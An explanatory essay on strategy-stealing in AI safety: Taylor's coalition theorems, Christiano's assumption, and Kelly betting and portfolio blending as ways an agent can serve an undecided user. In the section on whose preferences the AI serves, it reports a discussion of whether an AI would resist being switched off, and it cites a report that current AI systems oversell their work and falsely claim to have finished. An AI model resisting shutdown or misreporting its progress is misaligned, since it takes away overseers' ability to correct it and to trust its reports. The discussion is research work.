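Beliefs about the sun hold up rather well against Dai's attack, because a rival who misrepresents them risks losing energy. The user matches the others' 54 green panels and 36 blue ones with 6 green and 4 blue. Suppose one of the others, who owns 18 green and 12 blue, swaps 9 of the blue panels for green ones to mislead her. The others' panels are now 70% green, so her agent moves to 7 green and 3 blue. She still gets a tenth of the energy under either sun. The deceiver's share, previously 30% under either sun, rises to 38.6% if the sun turns green but falls to 10% if it turns blue.

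A deceptive rival can profit only by swapping back after the agent has copied it and before the sun changes. If the agent has no time to respond, its user is left with too many green panels and falls behind if the sun turns blue. So the safest beliefs to copy are those the rival shows through assets that it can't sell quickly, or that it will still own when everyone finds out the answer.

A belief about who would win a war is much more dangerous to borrow, because the agent uses it to decide whether to accept the rival's offer. The agent could match the rival's investments without accepting its forecasts. If the rival spends 90% of its military budget on weapons that work only if S is true, the agent might do the same with its user's defence budget but still use its own probability of 0.01 when it considers a settlement. This removes most of what the rival gains by pretending. It doesn't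 help if S favours the rival however both sides invest, for example because the weapons need an ore found only on the rival's land. The agent also needs its own estimate, one good enough to bargain with, which borrowing was supposed to make unnecessary.

Dai later pointed to another limit in a discussion of Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). People may be unable to copy a strategy that is too complex or subtle for them to understand, even if nobody hides it. Christiano replied that the AI people deploy would value resources based on everything unaligned AIs know about which ones will be useful. An AI that well informed would be much harder to fool about S. But it could still lack a prior that its user would accept, because two parties can know all the same facts and disagree.

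If a question matters to the user but not to any rival, the AI may have no belief to copy. For example, a user might need to know whether a new medicine is safe for children, while a paperclip maximiser has no reason to find out. Another comment under Taylor's post describes an extreme case, in which every agent needs to predict different facts and it is possible to tell which predictions matter to humans. Part of the AI's own prior might then be malign and make bad predictions only on the ones that matter to humans.

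The worry concerns the universal prior, a theoretical ideal that gives some probability to every hypothesis a computer program can express and more to the simpler ones. Some of those programs might describe worlds containing intelligent beings who predict accurately until an AI relies on them and then mislead it for their own ends. The commenter concluded that copying doesn't solve this problem and that we still need a benign prior. Taylor agreed that a prior which favours some values over others is a problem. She counted the malign beings among the agents that the user's AI has to compete with, and said that working out their prior would take more analysis.

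## A majority that copies a minority's strategies

In the examples so far, one user has copied rivals who own far more than she does. Taylor's follow-up post, *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*, is about a large group that copies a small one. She proved that the large group can secure roughly its proportion of the resources without taking a position on the disputed fact. In 2019, Christiano used her result to argue that people with aligned AI could keep most of the influence over the future even if some AI systems were unaligned.

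### Taylor's game

The game has *n* players and an unknown fact *x*, such as the colour of the sun. Every player chooses an action without seeing what the others choose. The actions and the fact then determine how the players divide one unit of resources. No share is negative. Taylor calls the game "unit-sum" because the shares add up to one. The game is symmetric if two players who swapped actions would also swap shares, leaving everyone else's share unchanged.

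A coalition is a set of players who choose their actions together. Its policy is the rule they use to choose, which can involve chance, such as flipping one coin for all of them.

Suppose twelve households each buy one solar panel, and those whose panels work under the new sun divide the electricity equally. If no panel works, all twelve share the output of an old generator. This is a symmetric unit-sum game with twelve players.

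Taylor showed that in some games a majority can expect to win almost all the resources. Suppose twelve players each name a number from 1 to 100, and those who named the most popular number divide the resources equally. Nine of the players form a coalition, draw a number at random and all name it, so theirs is certain to be the most popular. Each of the other three has a 1% chance of naming it too, and together they can expect at most 0.3% of the resources. With more numbers to choose from, they can expect even less. Taylor's first theorem is that for any number of players, and any share of the resources below 100%, there is a symmetric unit-sum game in which every majority coalition can expect to win at least that share.

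No strategy can guarantee a minority a decent share in every symmetric game. A user with a tenth of the solar panels can keep a tenth of the energy by matching, because the other owners cannot exclude her. But in the number game she would get almost nothing whatever she did. Taylor therefore turned to what a majority can guarantee.

### Splitting the majority into copies

Her second theorem concerns a coalition that contains at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players, where *k* is a whole number greater than 1. Given the other players' policies, the coalition has a policy that secures an expected share of at least (*k* − 1)/*k*, whatever *x* is.

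To prove this, suppose nine households face a coalition of three, so that *k* is 4. The nine divide into three groups of three, and each group follows the opposing coalition's policy. If that policy involves a coin flip, each group flips its own coin. All four groups of three now have the same policy and, because the game is symmetric, the same expected share, which is a quarter. The nine households together can therefore expect three quarters.

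If the coalition doesn't divide evenly into groups of the right size, the leftover members can do anything. Whatever they win still belongs to the coalition, so the opposing group can expect at most 1/*k* as before.

| Majority and minority | How the majority splits | Guaranteed expected share | Its proportion of the players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 against 1 | 11 groups of 1 | 91.7% | 91.7% |
| 10 against 2 | 5 groups of 2 | 83.3% | 83.3% |
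| 9 against 3 | 3 groups of 3 | 75% | 75% |
| 8 against 4 | 2 groups of 4 | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| 7 against 5 | 1 group of 5, with 2 left over | 50% | 58.3% |

Suppose the three opposing households buy two green panels and one blue one. The nine copy that ratio and buy six green and three blue. Under a green sun, eight panels work and the nine households own six of them. Under a blue sun, four panels work and the nine own three. The nine get 75% of the electricity either way.

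If the three households instead flip one coin to choose a colour for all of them, the guarantee holds only on average. When the sun is green, there is a 1 in 16 chance that the nine households' three coins all come up blue while the three opposing households choose green and take everything.

The nine households don't need a probability for a green sun, because the four groups have the same prospects as each other whether the sun is green or blue. If the minority has bet on the wrong colour, so have its copies. The nine also don't need to know the rules for dividing the electricity, as long as the rules treat everyone alike.

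A coalition that knows the rules can sometimes do better than it would by copying the minority. Against the three households that flip one coin, the nine could buy five green panels and four blue ones. They would then expect about 81% of the electricity under a green sun and 79% under a blue one.

But the majority has to know the minority's policy. Suppose the nine households expect the other three to buy two green panels and one blue, so they buy six green and three blue. If the three buy only blue panels instead, the nine get just half of the electricity under a blue sun. Taylor's players also have no private information about *x*. If the minority had an astronomer who could predict the colour, the majority would need one too.

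Taylor also considered that a small coalition can probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse. In the number game, a single leak from the nine players would let the other three name the right number and take a quarter of the resources. The copying policy is less vulnerable to spying because the three groups act independently and have no secret to share with one another. Each group needs only as much coordination as the minority has.

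### A majority that loses

A majority can lose a symmetric zero-sum game. Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, soon found this after first thinking that Taylor's second theorem was weaker than it seemed. He had reasoned that subtracting 1/*n* from every player's share makes the shares add up to zero instead of one, so the theorem appeared to mean only that a majority can avoid losing such a game.

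Another participant proposed a simplified version of his example, in which five players each choose red or blue. Those who choose the more popular colour pay 1 each, and the others split the payments. If everyone chooses the same colour, nobody pays.

Two of the players form a coalition, and one chooses red while the other chooses blue. The other three can't avoid a loss, even if they see these choices first. If all three choose blue, they pay 3 between them. They do best if two choose blue and one chooses red. The three players on blue then pay 1 each, and the two on red receive 1.5 each, so the larger coalition loses 0.5 in total and the smaller one gains 0.5.

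The larger coalition loses because of its third member. Its other two members can copy the opposing pair's strategies exactly, and the two pairs then do equally well. But the third member always makes one colour more popular, and the two pairs split what he pays.

Armstrong's result doesn't contradict Taylor's theorem. If we add 1 to each player's result and divide by 5, the colour game becomes a unit-sum game again, and the three players get exactly half of the resources, although they make up 60% of the players. Taylor's theorem guarantees them half, and this game shows that no theorem could guarantee them more. Armstrong's general version, which has as many colours as the minority has members, shows the same for majorities of other sizes. In the game with 100 colours, for example, a coalition of 199 players against 100 has almost two thirds of the players but can't get more than half of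 the resources.

The gap is much smaller for very large majorities. A coalition with 98.5% of the players can guarantee itself an expected share of 98.48%. Taylor considered her theorem good news for a world in which a large majority of powerful AI systems are aligned with human values, and Armstrong's example hardly affects that case.

### Influence to use later

Suppose people with aligned AI control 99% of the world's resources and an unaligned AI controls 1%. Taylor argues that the people could divide into 99 groups that each gain influence as effectively as the unaligned AI, so they would expect to end up with 99% of the influence. The premise is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people of similar size has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of flexible influence. Christiano named this premise the strategy-stealing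 assumption.

Flexible influence is influence that people can decide how to use later. They need it because they don't yet know what they want in the long run, whereas an AI that maximises paperclips does. Making money is the easiest strategy to copy, because an aligned AI can do exactly what an unaligned AI does and put the profits in a different bank account.

Keeping options open can be expensive, though. Suppose a user and a paperclip maximiser each have $100, and a machine that makes only paperclips costs 20% less than one that can make anything. If the user buys machines that can make anything, the maximiser can buy 125 machines for every 100 she buys, which leaves her with 44% of the total capacity instead of half. The assumption is approximately true only if such discounts are small or rare.

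*Disentangling Perspectives On Strategy-Stealing in AI Safety* (2021) explains that the name "strategy-stealing" comes from game theory. In some symmetric games where an extra move never hurts, we can prove that the second player has no guaranteed way to win. If there were one, the first player could make any opening move and then use the same strategy, without having to spy on the second player. Likewise, Christiano meant that an aligned AI would find its strategy by whatever procedure the unaligned AI used, not by watching its rival and imitating it. Dai suggested "strategy matching" as a better name.

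This version is harder to exploit by adopting a belief in order to be copied, but it loses the advantage that Taylor's theorem offers undecided users. Her majority needs no belief about the sun because it copies the minority's actual policy. An aligned AI that works out its own strategy has to start from some prior. If that prior differs from its rival's, the two can choose different mixes of panels, and the guarantee no longer holds.

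*Disentangling Perspectives On Strategy-Stealing in AI Safety* also questions how much Taylor's theorems support the assumption. The first theorem is about a very specific game, and the second requires a coalition of a certain size that already knows the other players' strategies. Christiano thought the assumption was not strictly true, but close enough that we can basically act as if it were. In a poll on his post, 23 readers gave a probability that he was right about this, and the median was 28%.

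### What an undecided user can't copy

Christiano listed eleven ways the assumption could fail. He thought the most important was failing to align AI at all. Several of the others are worse for people whose views are still open.

Persuasion is one weakness of an AI whose goal is to do whatever its user wants, because a rival can redirect the AI by changing the user's mind. A paperclip maximiser doesn't have this weakness because its goal is fixed. A rival can also exploit the user by changing her beliefs about facts. For example, a rival who owns mostly blue panels could persuade an undecided user that the sun will turn green, then buy her blue panels cheaply. Christiano noted that people could protect themselves by talking to others only under very controlled conditions, but that many would not accept such isolation.

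Some views are also easier to argue for than others. Christiano imagined a world in which it is easy to win people over to a simple ideology, such as making the universe as complex as possible, but harder to win them over to subtler values. People with subtler values therefore can't copy the ideologues' campaign. He thought this might matter more than the vulnerability of any one user, because it can happen before anyone builds powerful AI.

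Undecided people may also spend too little on gaining influence. Suppose an unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and spends all of it on influencing the future, while people spend a tenth of their 99%. The AI then accounts for about 9% of the spending. Christiano described this as a one-time advantage that the majority might offset by taxing savers. Dai found that too glib. If people would decide on reflection that they should have cared more about the long term, even a one-time loss could deprive them of much of what the universe has to offer. If a user hasn't decided how much she cares about the distant future, it is unclear how much her AI should save for it.

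Other failures arise because real shares don't always come from a fixed total. One is the threat of mutual destruction, which Christiano thought a group with 1% of the population might use to demand half of everything. Nobody can make such a threat in Taylor's game, because the shares add up to one whatever the players do. Her players also act at the same moment, whereas in a real conflict one side might eliminate the other before it could copy anything.

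Lukas Finnveden, who grouped the failures Christiano described, pointed out that small groups can also gain by letting large ones pay for things that everyone needs. Suppose a majority has $90 and a minority has $30, and a flood will destroy a quarter of everything unless someone builds a $20 dam. The minority won't build it, because it would have $10 left instead of $22.50. The majority should build it, because it would have $70 instead of $67.50, but its share of the wealth then falls from 75% to 70%.

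Recklessness is a harder problem for someone with open beliefs. For example, a rival that doesn't care about extinction will build a new kind of reactor that would double its wealth but has an unknown chance of killing everyone. The majority needs to know that chance to decide whether to build one too, and, as in the dark sun example, it can't learn this by copying. Taylor's theorem doesn't cover facts that affect whether any resources will be left, only those that affect how the players divide them.

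Christiano did not expect recklessness to matter much, because he thought extinction would be far easier to cause deliberately than by accident. He also noted that a large majority could stop the minority instead of copying it. That would work against the reactor, but the majority must first judge whether the reactor is dangerous enough to justify stopping it.

### Whose preferences the AI serves

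Dai thought the strategy-stealing assumption conflicted with Christiano's aim of building AI systems that respect their users' short-term preferences and are corrigible, meaning that they cooperate when people try to correct them or shut them down. Users make many mistakes that an ideal strategist would avoid. Dai argued that an AI that goes along with those mistakes will fall behind one that doesn't, especially if unaligned AIs are ready to exploit the mistakes.

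He compared the user to someone playing chess against a superhuman AI. She may know that her opponent is taking better positions, but she can keep up only by handing every move to an AI of her own that plays to win, and then she would no longer be correcting anything.

Christiano replied that he meant preferences like "make me money, and make sure I stay in control of it", or an instruction to acquire flexible influence, rather than an instruction to start a car company because the user has heard that car companies are profitable. He also meant preferences on reflection, which are what the user would want after careful thought and may differ from what she would say if asked now. A user often can't tell which resources will help her, but she still wants her AI to gather them.

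Dai objected that Christiano's earlier writing described much narrower preferences, such as wanting an appointment scheduled for Tuesday. He suspected that Christiano relied on narrow preferences to argue that the AI would be safe and on broad ones to argue that it could compete. Christiano answered that the narrow versions were steps in training an AI, and that the AI that people eventually deploy would learn from a smarter one.

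The idea also confused Abram Demski, who wondered whether an AI that serves short-term preferences on reflection would feed us candy, since we like the taste and avoid candy only because of its later effects. Christiano explained that these preferences are about what happens soon, but that the user can rank those events by their later consequences. A user who would refuse candy for her health therefore has a short-term preference against it.

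Dai then asked whether an AI might resist its user's attempt to turn it off if it believes she would, on reflection, want it to keep running. Christiano agreed that preferences on reflection could favour an AI that isn't corrigible. He suggested that designers might want to enforce corrigibility anyway, as a precaution.

### How much the AI has to predict

Christiano's reply is strongest when the AI only has to keep its user's options open. He argued that even an AI that understood nothing about its user should at least look for a strategy that helps with many different long-term goals. Such an AI needs to assume only that, after careful thought, she would rather have kept her share of the resources than lost it, which few people would dispute. It hardly needs to predict what she would believe.

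The AI needs a real prediction when it must choose between options that work out well in different worlds. If the user has no prior about the sun, there may be no fact about which colour she would come to expect. Her expectation could depend on what she read first or whom she talked to.

The AI might also substitute its own opinion for hers. Suppose it gives a green sun a probability of 0.8 and thinks its reasoning is sound. It will probably predict that a thoughtful user would reach the same conclusion. In the earlier example, where other people own 54 green panels and 36 blue ones, it would then spend her whole budget on 10 green panels and leave her with nothing under a blue sun. The AI would describe this as serving her preferences on reflection, but it would buy the same panels if it acted on its own estimate. Nobody could check its prediction, since she hasn't done the reflecting.

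Christiano's precaution about the off switch suggests a similar one for beliefs. The AI could keep hedging or asking the user even when it is confident of what she would conclude. This would reduce her expected gain when the AI was right, but it would also limit her losses when it was wrong.

### Influence that is flexible only in name

A user benefits less from keeping her share of the resources if her AI can use them well for only some purposes. In *Operationalizing compatibility with strategy stealing* (2020), Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, asked whether a single AI system, or the procedure used to train it, is equally good at pursuing different goals.

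To compare goals, Hubinger measures optimisation power in bits. He ranks everything an AI could do from best to worst for a given goal, giving simpler courses of action more weight. If the AI does as well as a random pick from the top 1/1,024 of this list, it has 10 bits of optimisation power for that goal, since 1,024 is 2 to the power of 10. If it does only as well as a random pick from the top eighth, it has 3 bits. A training procedure is compatible with strategy stealing if the systems it produces have about the same number of bits for every goal that people might want them to pursue.

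Because the measure uses ranks, an AI can score equally well on an easy goal and a hard one. But the score depends on how we weight the list, and one commenter pointed out that Hubinger's way of measuring simplicity could give strange results.

Hubinger's example is an AI that is aligned in the sense that it tries to do whatever Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, tells it to. Pichai wants Google to make money, but he presumably also wants his family to be safe and the world to be in good shape. If the AI is much better at making money than at improving the world, he might give it a lot of power to pursue profit, not realising that his other goals will suffer in the long run. Competition from companies with similar systems might also leave him little choice.

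An undecided user faces the same problem later. Her AI might preserve her share of the world's wealth for twenty years while she works out what she wants. It can help her at once if she decides on more money. But if she wants a fairer society, which is much harder to measure, she may achieve far less with her wealth than a rival with a simpler goal could with the same amount.

Hubinger thought that the training procedures of 2020 favoured goals that are easy to measure. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a more recent post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes behaviour that fits his view. It reports that current AI systems often oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they clearly haven't. The post draws on personal experience, so it doesn't establish how common this behaviour is, but the failures it describes occur mostly on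 larger and more difficult tasks. Looking after someone's interests until she makes up her mind is a very large task, and she would find it hard to tell from a favourable progress report whether her AI was doing it well.

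## A betting market and the price of having no opinion

Counting a rival's solar panels or learning a minority's plans can take a lot of work. In a betting market the agent can skip most of it, because anyone can work out from the price how the other bettors have divided their money. A market also lets us calculate what an undecided client gives up by matching, and when she would have done better to follow a hunch.

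Suppose a client gives her agent $100 to bet on a long series of yes-or-no questions. For each question, a "yes" ticket costs 60 cents and a "no" ticket costs 40 cents, and the ticket that matches the answer pays $1. If the client thinks that yes has a probability of 0.8 each time, a yes ticket is worth 80 cents to her. The agent would maximise her expected wealth by spending all the money on yes tickets for every question. But a single no would lose all of it, and even if the client is right about the probability, she has only an 11% chance of having any money left after ten bets.

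### Kelly's rule

Kelly betting, which John Kelly proposed in 1956, maximises the expected logarithm of wealth instead. On a logarithmic scale, doubling one's money and halving it are equal and opposite steps. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a Kelly bettor never stakes everything on an answer that she thinks might be wrong. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) notes that over an endless series of bets she will, with probability 1, grow richer than an otherwise identical bettor who follows another rule.

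If *p* is her probability for yes and *m* is the price of a yes ticket, she stakes a fraction (*p* − *m*)/(1 − *m*) of her wealth on yes whenever *p* is higher than *m*. For our client, that is 0.2/0.4, or half. She spends $50 on 83.3 tickets and keeps the other $50, so she ends up with $133.33 after a yes and $50 after a no.

She would get the same result by spending $80 on yes tickets and $20 on no tickets. A Kelly bettor can therefore ignore the price and divide her money in proportion to her beliefs. This makes her more moderate than someone who maximises expected share. The solar-panel user who thought a green sun and a blue sun equally likely would get the largest expected share from 1 green panel and 9 blue ones. If she maximised the expected logarithm of her share, she would buy about 5 of each.

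### How the bets set the price

Beygelzimer and colleagues asked what happens if everyone in a market bets this way, takes the price as given and pays no fees. Suppose one bettor has $75 and gives yes a probability of 0.7, and another has $25 and gives it 0.3. The first puts $52.50 on yes and $22.50 on no, and the second puts $7.50 on yes and $17.50 on no. Together they have $60 on yes and $40 on no. The winning side collects the whole $100, so a claim to $1 if the answer is yes costs 60 cents. This price is the average of the two beliefs, weighted by wealth: 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.6. Beygelzimer and colleagues proved that the price equals this weighted average for any number of Kelly bettors.

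If the answer is yes, the first bettor collects $87.50 and the second $12.50. In general, a yes multiplies a bettor's wealth by *p*/*m*, and a no multiplies it by (1 − *p*)/(1 − *m*). Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence, changes probabilities the same way. Suppose a statistician is sure that one of the two bettors has the right odds, and 75% confident that it is the first. After a yes, she should be 87.5% confident, which is also the first bettor's new share of the money. If both bettors keep their beliefs, the next price will be 0.65, which is also the probability the statistician will give another yes. A wealth-weighted average therefore changes for a good reason when wealth moves because predictions succeed or fail, unlike Christiano's average of rivals' beliefs after the patent lawsuit.

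A client who adopts the price as her belief has *p* = *m*, so both multipliers are 1. If she joins this market with $10, her agent puts $6 on yes and $4 on no and collects $10 whatever the answer, so her share of the money never changes. She doesn't affect the price either, since the total still divides 60/40. In this market, matching has the same result as not betting, because the bets only move money from one bettor to another.

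### What an opinion is worth

Whether the client would gain from following her own belief depends on how often the answer is really yes. Suppose this happens a fraction *f* of the time and the price stays at *m*. Using the two multipliers, the logarithm of her wealth changes on average by

*f* ln(*p*/*m*) + (1 − *f*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *m*))

with each bet. To see when this is positive, we need a measure of how far a probability is from the truth. Relative entropy is such a measure. For a probability *p* it is

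D(*p*) = *f* ln(*f*/*p*) + (1 − *f*) ln((1 − *f*)/(1 − *p*)),

which is zero when *p* equals *f* and grows as *p* moves away from it in either direction. If we expand the logarithms, the client's growth rate comes out as D(*m*) − D(*p*). Following her belief therefore beats matching in the long run only if the belief is closer to the truth than the price is.

Suppose the true frequency is 0.7, the price is 0.6 and the client's belief is 0.8. The price and the belief are both off by 0.1, but D(0.6) is 0.0216 and D(0.8) is 0.0282. The client's error is larger because relative entropy depends on ratios, and she puts only 20% of her money on "no", which comes up 30% of the time. She loses about 0.66% per bet, so after 100 bets with 70 yeses she has 0.52 times her original wealth. An agent that bet as if the probability were 0.7, halfway between her belief and the price, would have multiplied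 her wealth by 8.7.

| Probability the agent bets on | Her wealth after 65 yeses | After 70 yeses | After 75 yeses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (the price) | × 1 | × 1 | × 1 |
| 0.65 | × 1.7 | × 4.9 | × 14 |
| 0.7 (an even blend) | × 0.95 | × 8.7 | × 79 |
| 0.75 | × 0.14 | × 4.6 | × 146 |
| 0.8 (the client's belief) | × 0.004 | × 0.52 | × 70 |

About one run in six has 65 yeses or fewer, and about one in six has 75 or more. With bad luck, a client who followed her own belief would have almost nothing left. The gains in the table also assume that she is too small to affect the price. A bettor who starts with 5% of the money can't multiply her share by 79, and as the better-informed bettors get richer, the price moves towards their beliefs, leaving less to win.

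Since no belief can have a relative entropy below zero, D(*m*) is the most that anyone can gain per bet over a client who matches. This is what having no opinion costs her. The cost is 2.2% per bet at a price of 0.6. At a price of 0.69, someone who knew the true frequency would gain only about 2% over all 100 bets, which few clients would mind forgoing.

### Trusting the client part of the way

Fractional Kelly betting means staking only some fixed fraction of what Kelly's rule recommends. Gamblers usually do this because the full stakes make their wealth too volatile, or because they worry that their odds are wrong. Beygelzimer and colleagues give it another justification. Staking a fraction λ of the Kelly amount is exactly the same as staking the full amount on the blended belief

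λ*p* + (1 − λ)*m*.

The even blend in the table is therefore half-Kelly betting. Our client would spend $25 on yes tickets instead of $50, and end with $116.67 after a yes or $75 after a no.

λ sets how far an agent defers to its client. At 0 the agent hedges completely by matching the other bettors, and at 1 it acts on the client's elicited belief. In between, it treats what she says as evidence. If her opinion is as informative as 20 observations of similar questions and the market price is as informative as 60, λ should be 20/(20 + 60), or a quarter.

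A small λ makes a client's exaggeration much less harmful. Suppose she gives a probability of 0.99 when the true probability is 0.7 and the market price is 0.6. An agent that followed her completely would typically lose about half her money with each bet. An agent with λ at a quarter would bet as if the probability were 0.6975, and would typically multiply her wealth by about 8.7 over 100 bets, which is close to the maximum. Whenever the true probability is on the same side of the price as her belief, an agent with a small enough λ makes money in the long run.

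But if the client's belief is on the wrong side of the price, she will typically lose money at any λ above zero. If she says 0.5 and the agent blends it equally with the price, she typically ends up with 8% of her original wealth. So the agent has to know whether she can tell if the price is too high or too low, and she may not know this herself.

Beygelzimer and colleagues suggest that the agent could learn the fraction by treating the client and the market as two experts and giving more weight to whichever has predicted better. For example, the agent could divide her $100 equally between two accounts, matching the market with one and following her belief with the other. After a yes, the second account grows from $50 to $66.67, so 57% of the money now follows her belief. After a no, it falls to $25, a third of the total. The first account still has $50 whatever happens, so she can never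 lose more than half of her money. She also ends up with at least half of what she would have had by following her belief alone.

This method finds the better of the two experts but not necessarily the best blend of them. After 100 bets with 70 yeses, the first account still has $50 and the second has $26, totaling $76. A fixed even blend would have produced $867. The agent could treat blends as additional experts. If it divided the money equally among the five rows of the table, the client would have about $394.

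In theory, λ should be zero for everybody. If all bettors are rational and know that the others are too, the price already reflects what each of them knows, and nobody has a reason to bet. People do bet, but many would do better to rely on the crowd. Beygelzimer and colleagues cite an online contest called ProbabilitySports, in which the simple average of all the predictions beat 99.7% of the participants.

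But if everyone took this advice, there would be no price to rely on. In a market of fractional Kelly bettors, the price is the average of their beliefs weighted by λ times wealth, so a client with λ at zero has no effect on it. Many undecided clients can safely match the price as long as someone else is betting on their own beliefs.

The agent could also blend the price with its own estimate instead of the client's. Research on AI forecasting gives some idea of a suitable weight. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) compared the average forecast of several language models with market prices. The models' Brier score, the average squared error of a forecast, was roughly twice the market's. The paper attributes the market's advantage to traders who know the subject, bet repeatedly and react to each other. In *AIA Forecaster* (2025), an AI forecasting system also did worse than the price on questions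 from liquid markets, where people trade a lot, but a blend that gave the AI about a third of the weight beat both. On an easier set of questions, the AI alone beat a blend with the price. A suitable λ for the agent's own opinion therefore depends on how good the market is and will probably rise as the models improve.

### Tilting a portfolio towards a client's views

Fund managers use a similar blend for whole portfolios. *Global Asset Allocation With Equities, Bonds, and Currencies* (Black and Litterman, 1991) describes a method the two developed at Goldman Sachs. Standard methods for choosing a portfolio require an expected return for every asset, but most investors have views about only a few. The Black–Litterman method fills in the rest with the returns at which demand for each asset would equal its supply if all investors had identical views.

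An investor with no views therefore holds the market portfolio, with each asset in proportion to its total value, apart from an adjustment for exchange rates. Black and Litterman rejected several other definitions of neutrality, such as equal expected returns for all countries, because they produced lopsided portfolios. They also pointed out that if 80% of the market is one asset and 20% is another, investors can't all hold half of each. Taylor's solar-panel buyer avoids an even split for a similar reason.

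The method matters most when the investor has one weak opinion. In Black and Litterman's example, she expects American bonds to do slightly better than the market's returns imply, and American shares slightly worse. A standard method puts 113% of her money into American bonds. To pay for them, it bets against American shares, and against Canadian and German bonds, about which she has given no opinion. With much the same view, the Black–Litterman method raises American bonds from 16% to 67% of her portfolio, cuts American shares from 30% to 3%, and leaves the other assets close to their market proportions.

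Those figures assume she is completely confident. If she is less confident, the method moves her back towards the market, as a smaller λ would. In a simpler example, the market implies the same return for three assets, and the investor thinks the first will beat the second by 2 percentage points. Because she is somewhat uncertain, the method uses a gap of 1.6 points, four fifths of the way from the market's gap of zero to hers. It also raises the expected return of the third asset, because the three tend to rise and fall together. An agent could use this method to apply a client's single opinion to many related choices.

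The method's weak point is that the client must say how confident she is in her views, and a client who isn't sure what she thinks about bonds may be even less sure of that. When a portfolio looks too extreme, Black and Litterman suggest reducing the confidence in the views behind it. This is sensible, but it means the confidence figure is partly chosen to produce an acceptable portfolio. An agent that lowered the figure without asking the client would replace her judgement with its own.

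Black and Litterman's discussion of benchmarks also fits the idea of relative power. If a manager has to keep up with a market index, cash is a risky investment, because the index might rise while her cash does not. Someone who wants to rank near the top of her profession should similarly measure her risk against her competitors' portfolios. Black and Litterman also work backwards from an existing portfolio to the views that would justify it, and find that those views can change a lot with the benchmark. An investor who has never thought about her benchmark may be betting on views she doesn't know she has.

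### Which beliefs end up in the price

An undecided client who matches keeps her share even if the price is inaccurate, but the price's accuracy determines how much she forgoes. Beygelzimer and colleagues measure accuracy by log loss, the logarithm of 1 divided by the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened. They prove that over any number of rounds, even if an adversary chooses the answers, the price's total log loss can exceed any one bettor's by at most ln(1/*w*), where *w* is the share of the money that the bettor started with. For example, a bettor who starts with 1% of the money can't end up with more than all of it, so she can't beat the price by more than a factor of 100 in total. That is a difference in log loss of at most about 4.6, or less than 0.005 per round over 1,000 rounds.

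They also simulated a market of 100 Kelly bettors who started with equal wealth and random beliefs, betting on an event with a true probability of 0.5. Over 150 rounds, the price followed the observed frequency of the event very closely, even though none of the bettors changed their beliefs. The event happened in 10 of the first 15 rounds, and by then the richest bettors were those who believed its probability was about 2/3. The money was spread over the 100 beliefs almost exactly as Bayes' rule would spread probability over them.

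When every bettor staked only a fifth of the Kelly amount, the price kept swinging after the observed frequency had settled. It behaved like an average in which each result counts 4% less with every round, so a result 17 rounds old has half the weight of the newest one. A client who matched this price would still keep her share, but she would be copying a forecast that overreacted to recent events.

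These 100 bettors had beliefs spread from 0 to 1, so one of them was always close to the truth. In *Betting Strategies, Market Selection, and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Kets, Pennock and colleagues simulated a market with only two bettors, who gave an event probabilities of 0.3 and 0.8 when the true probability was 0.6. With full Kelly betting, the second bettor eventually took all the money and the price settled at 0.8. By the relative-entropy formula, someone who knew the true probability could then gain about 11% per bet. When both bettors staked only a hundredth of the Kelly amount, both survived. The first held about 40% of the money and the second about 60%, so their errors cancelled out and the price averaged 0.6.

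Kets and colleagues conclude that inaccurate bettors can make a market more accurate by surviving. They support this with 1,000 runs of 100,000 rounds each, but could only conjecture the general rule. Their result is also about the average price, which can be right even if the price on a given day is wrong. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* argues similarly that a market which selects the single most accurate trader loses the benefit of opposite errors cancelling out. It studies traders who rely partly on the market consensus, as fractional Kelly bettors do.

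Economists have asked the same question about whole economies, where people also decide how much to save. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, showed that among equally patient people, those who predict accurately prosper and drive out those who don't. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, found that this depends on complete markets, in which people can trade on every possible outcome. In such markets, only patience and beliefs determine who survives.

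*Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) combines patience and accuracy in a survival index. The index is the logarithm of a trader's discount factor (the weight she gives to next year's benefits compared with this year's) minus the relative entropy of her beliefs. Any trader whose index is below the highest in the market eventually loses her share of the wealth. Suppose one trader knows that the true frequency is 0.7 and has a discount factor of 0.95, and another believes that it is 0.8 and has a discount factor of 0.98. Their indices are −0.051 and −0.048, so the second trader, who is wrong but more patient, ends up with all the wealth.

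Patience matters for an undecided client too. If she matches the price exactly but saves 95% of her wealth each year while everyone else saves 98%, her share of total wealth falls by about 3% a year and halves in about 22 years. Persuading her to spend less would prevent this more reliably than any bets her agent could choose.

When people can't trade on everything, accurate beliefs may not help a trader survive. Over-optimistic traders can bid up the price of an asset so much that well-informed traders prefer to spend their money now, and because they save less, they disappear from the market. The survey also reports work by Condie on traders who have a range of probabilities and choose whatever has the best worst case. If the economy's total wealth is the same whatever happens, these traders can avoid all bets and survive. But if total wealth varies and the true probability lies well inside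 their range, traders who know that probability will drive them out, because a trader who stays in safe assets misses the extra return that others earn for bearing risk.

That result doesn't apply to matching. A client who holds a fixed share of every asset, and saves as much as everyone else, keeps her share of total wealth whether that total rises or falls. Matching has the same effect as not betting in Beygelzimer and colleagues' market only because total wealth there never changes, unlike in the election example.

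### Questions that have no price

Most questions a client hasn't settled have no betting market. Nobody takes bets on whether she would be happier in another city, and a market on an obscure question may have so few traders that her agent's own bets would move the price. The agent can still match people's actual holdings if it can count them, as Taylor's agent counts solar panels. If it can't, it has nothing to blend with the client's opinion and no way to tell how much she loses by not having one.

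The long-run comparison is also of little use for judging a single bet. With a true probability of 0.7 and a price of 0.6, following the client's belief of 0.8 once gives her a 70% chance of $133.33 and a 30% chance of $50, for an average of $108.33. The even blend averages $104.17, and matching the market price gives her $100. Following her exaggerated belief has the highest expected return on one question, although over 100 questions it typically loses money. Whether the average or the typical result matters more to her depends on her attitude to risk, which relative entropy doesn't measure.

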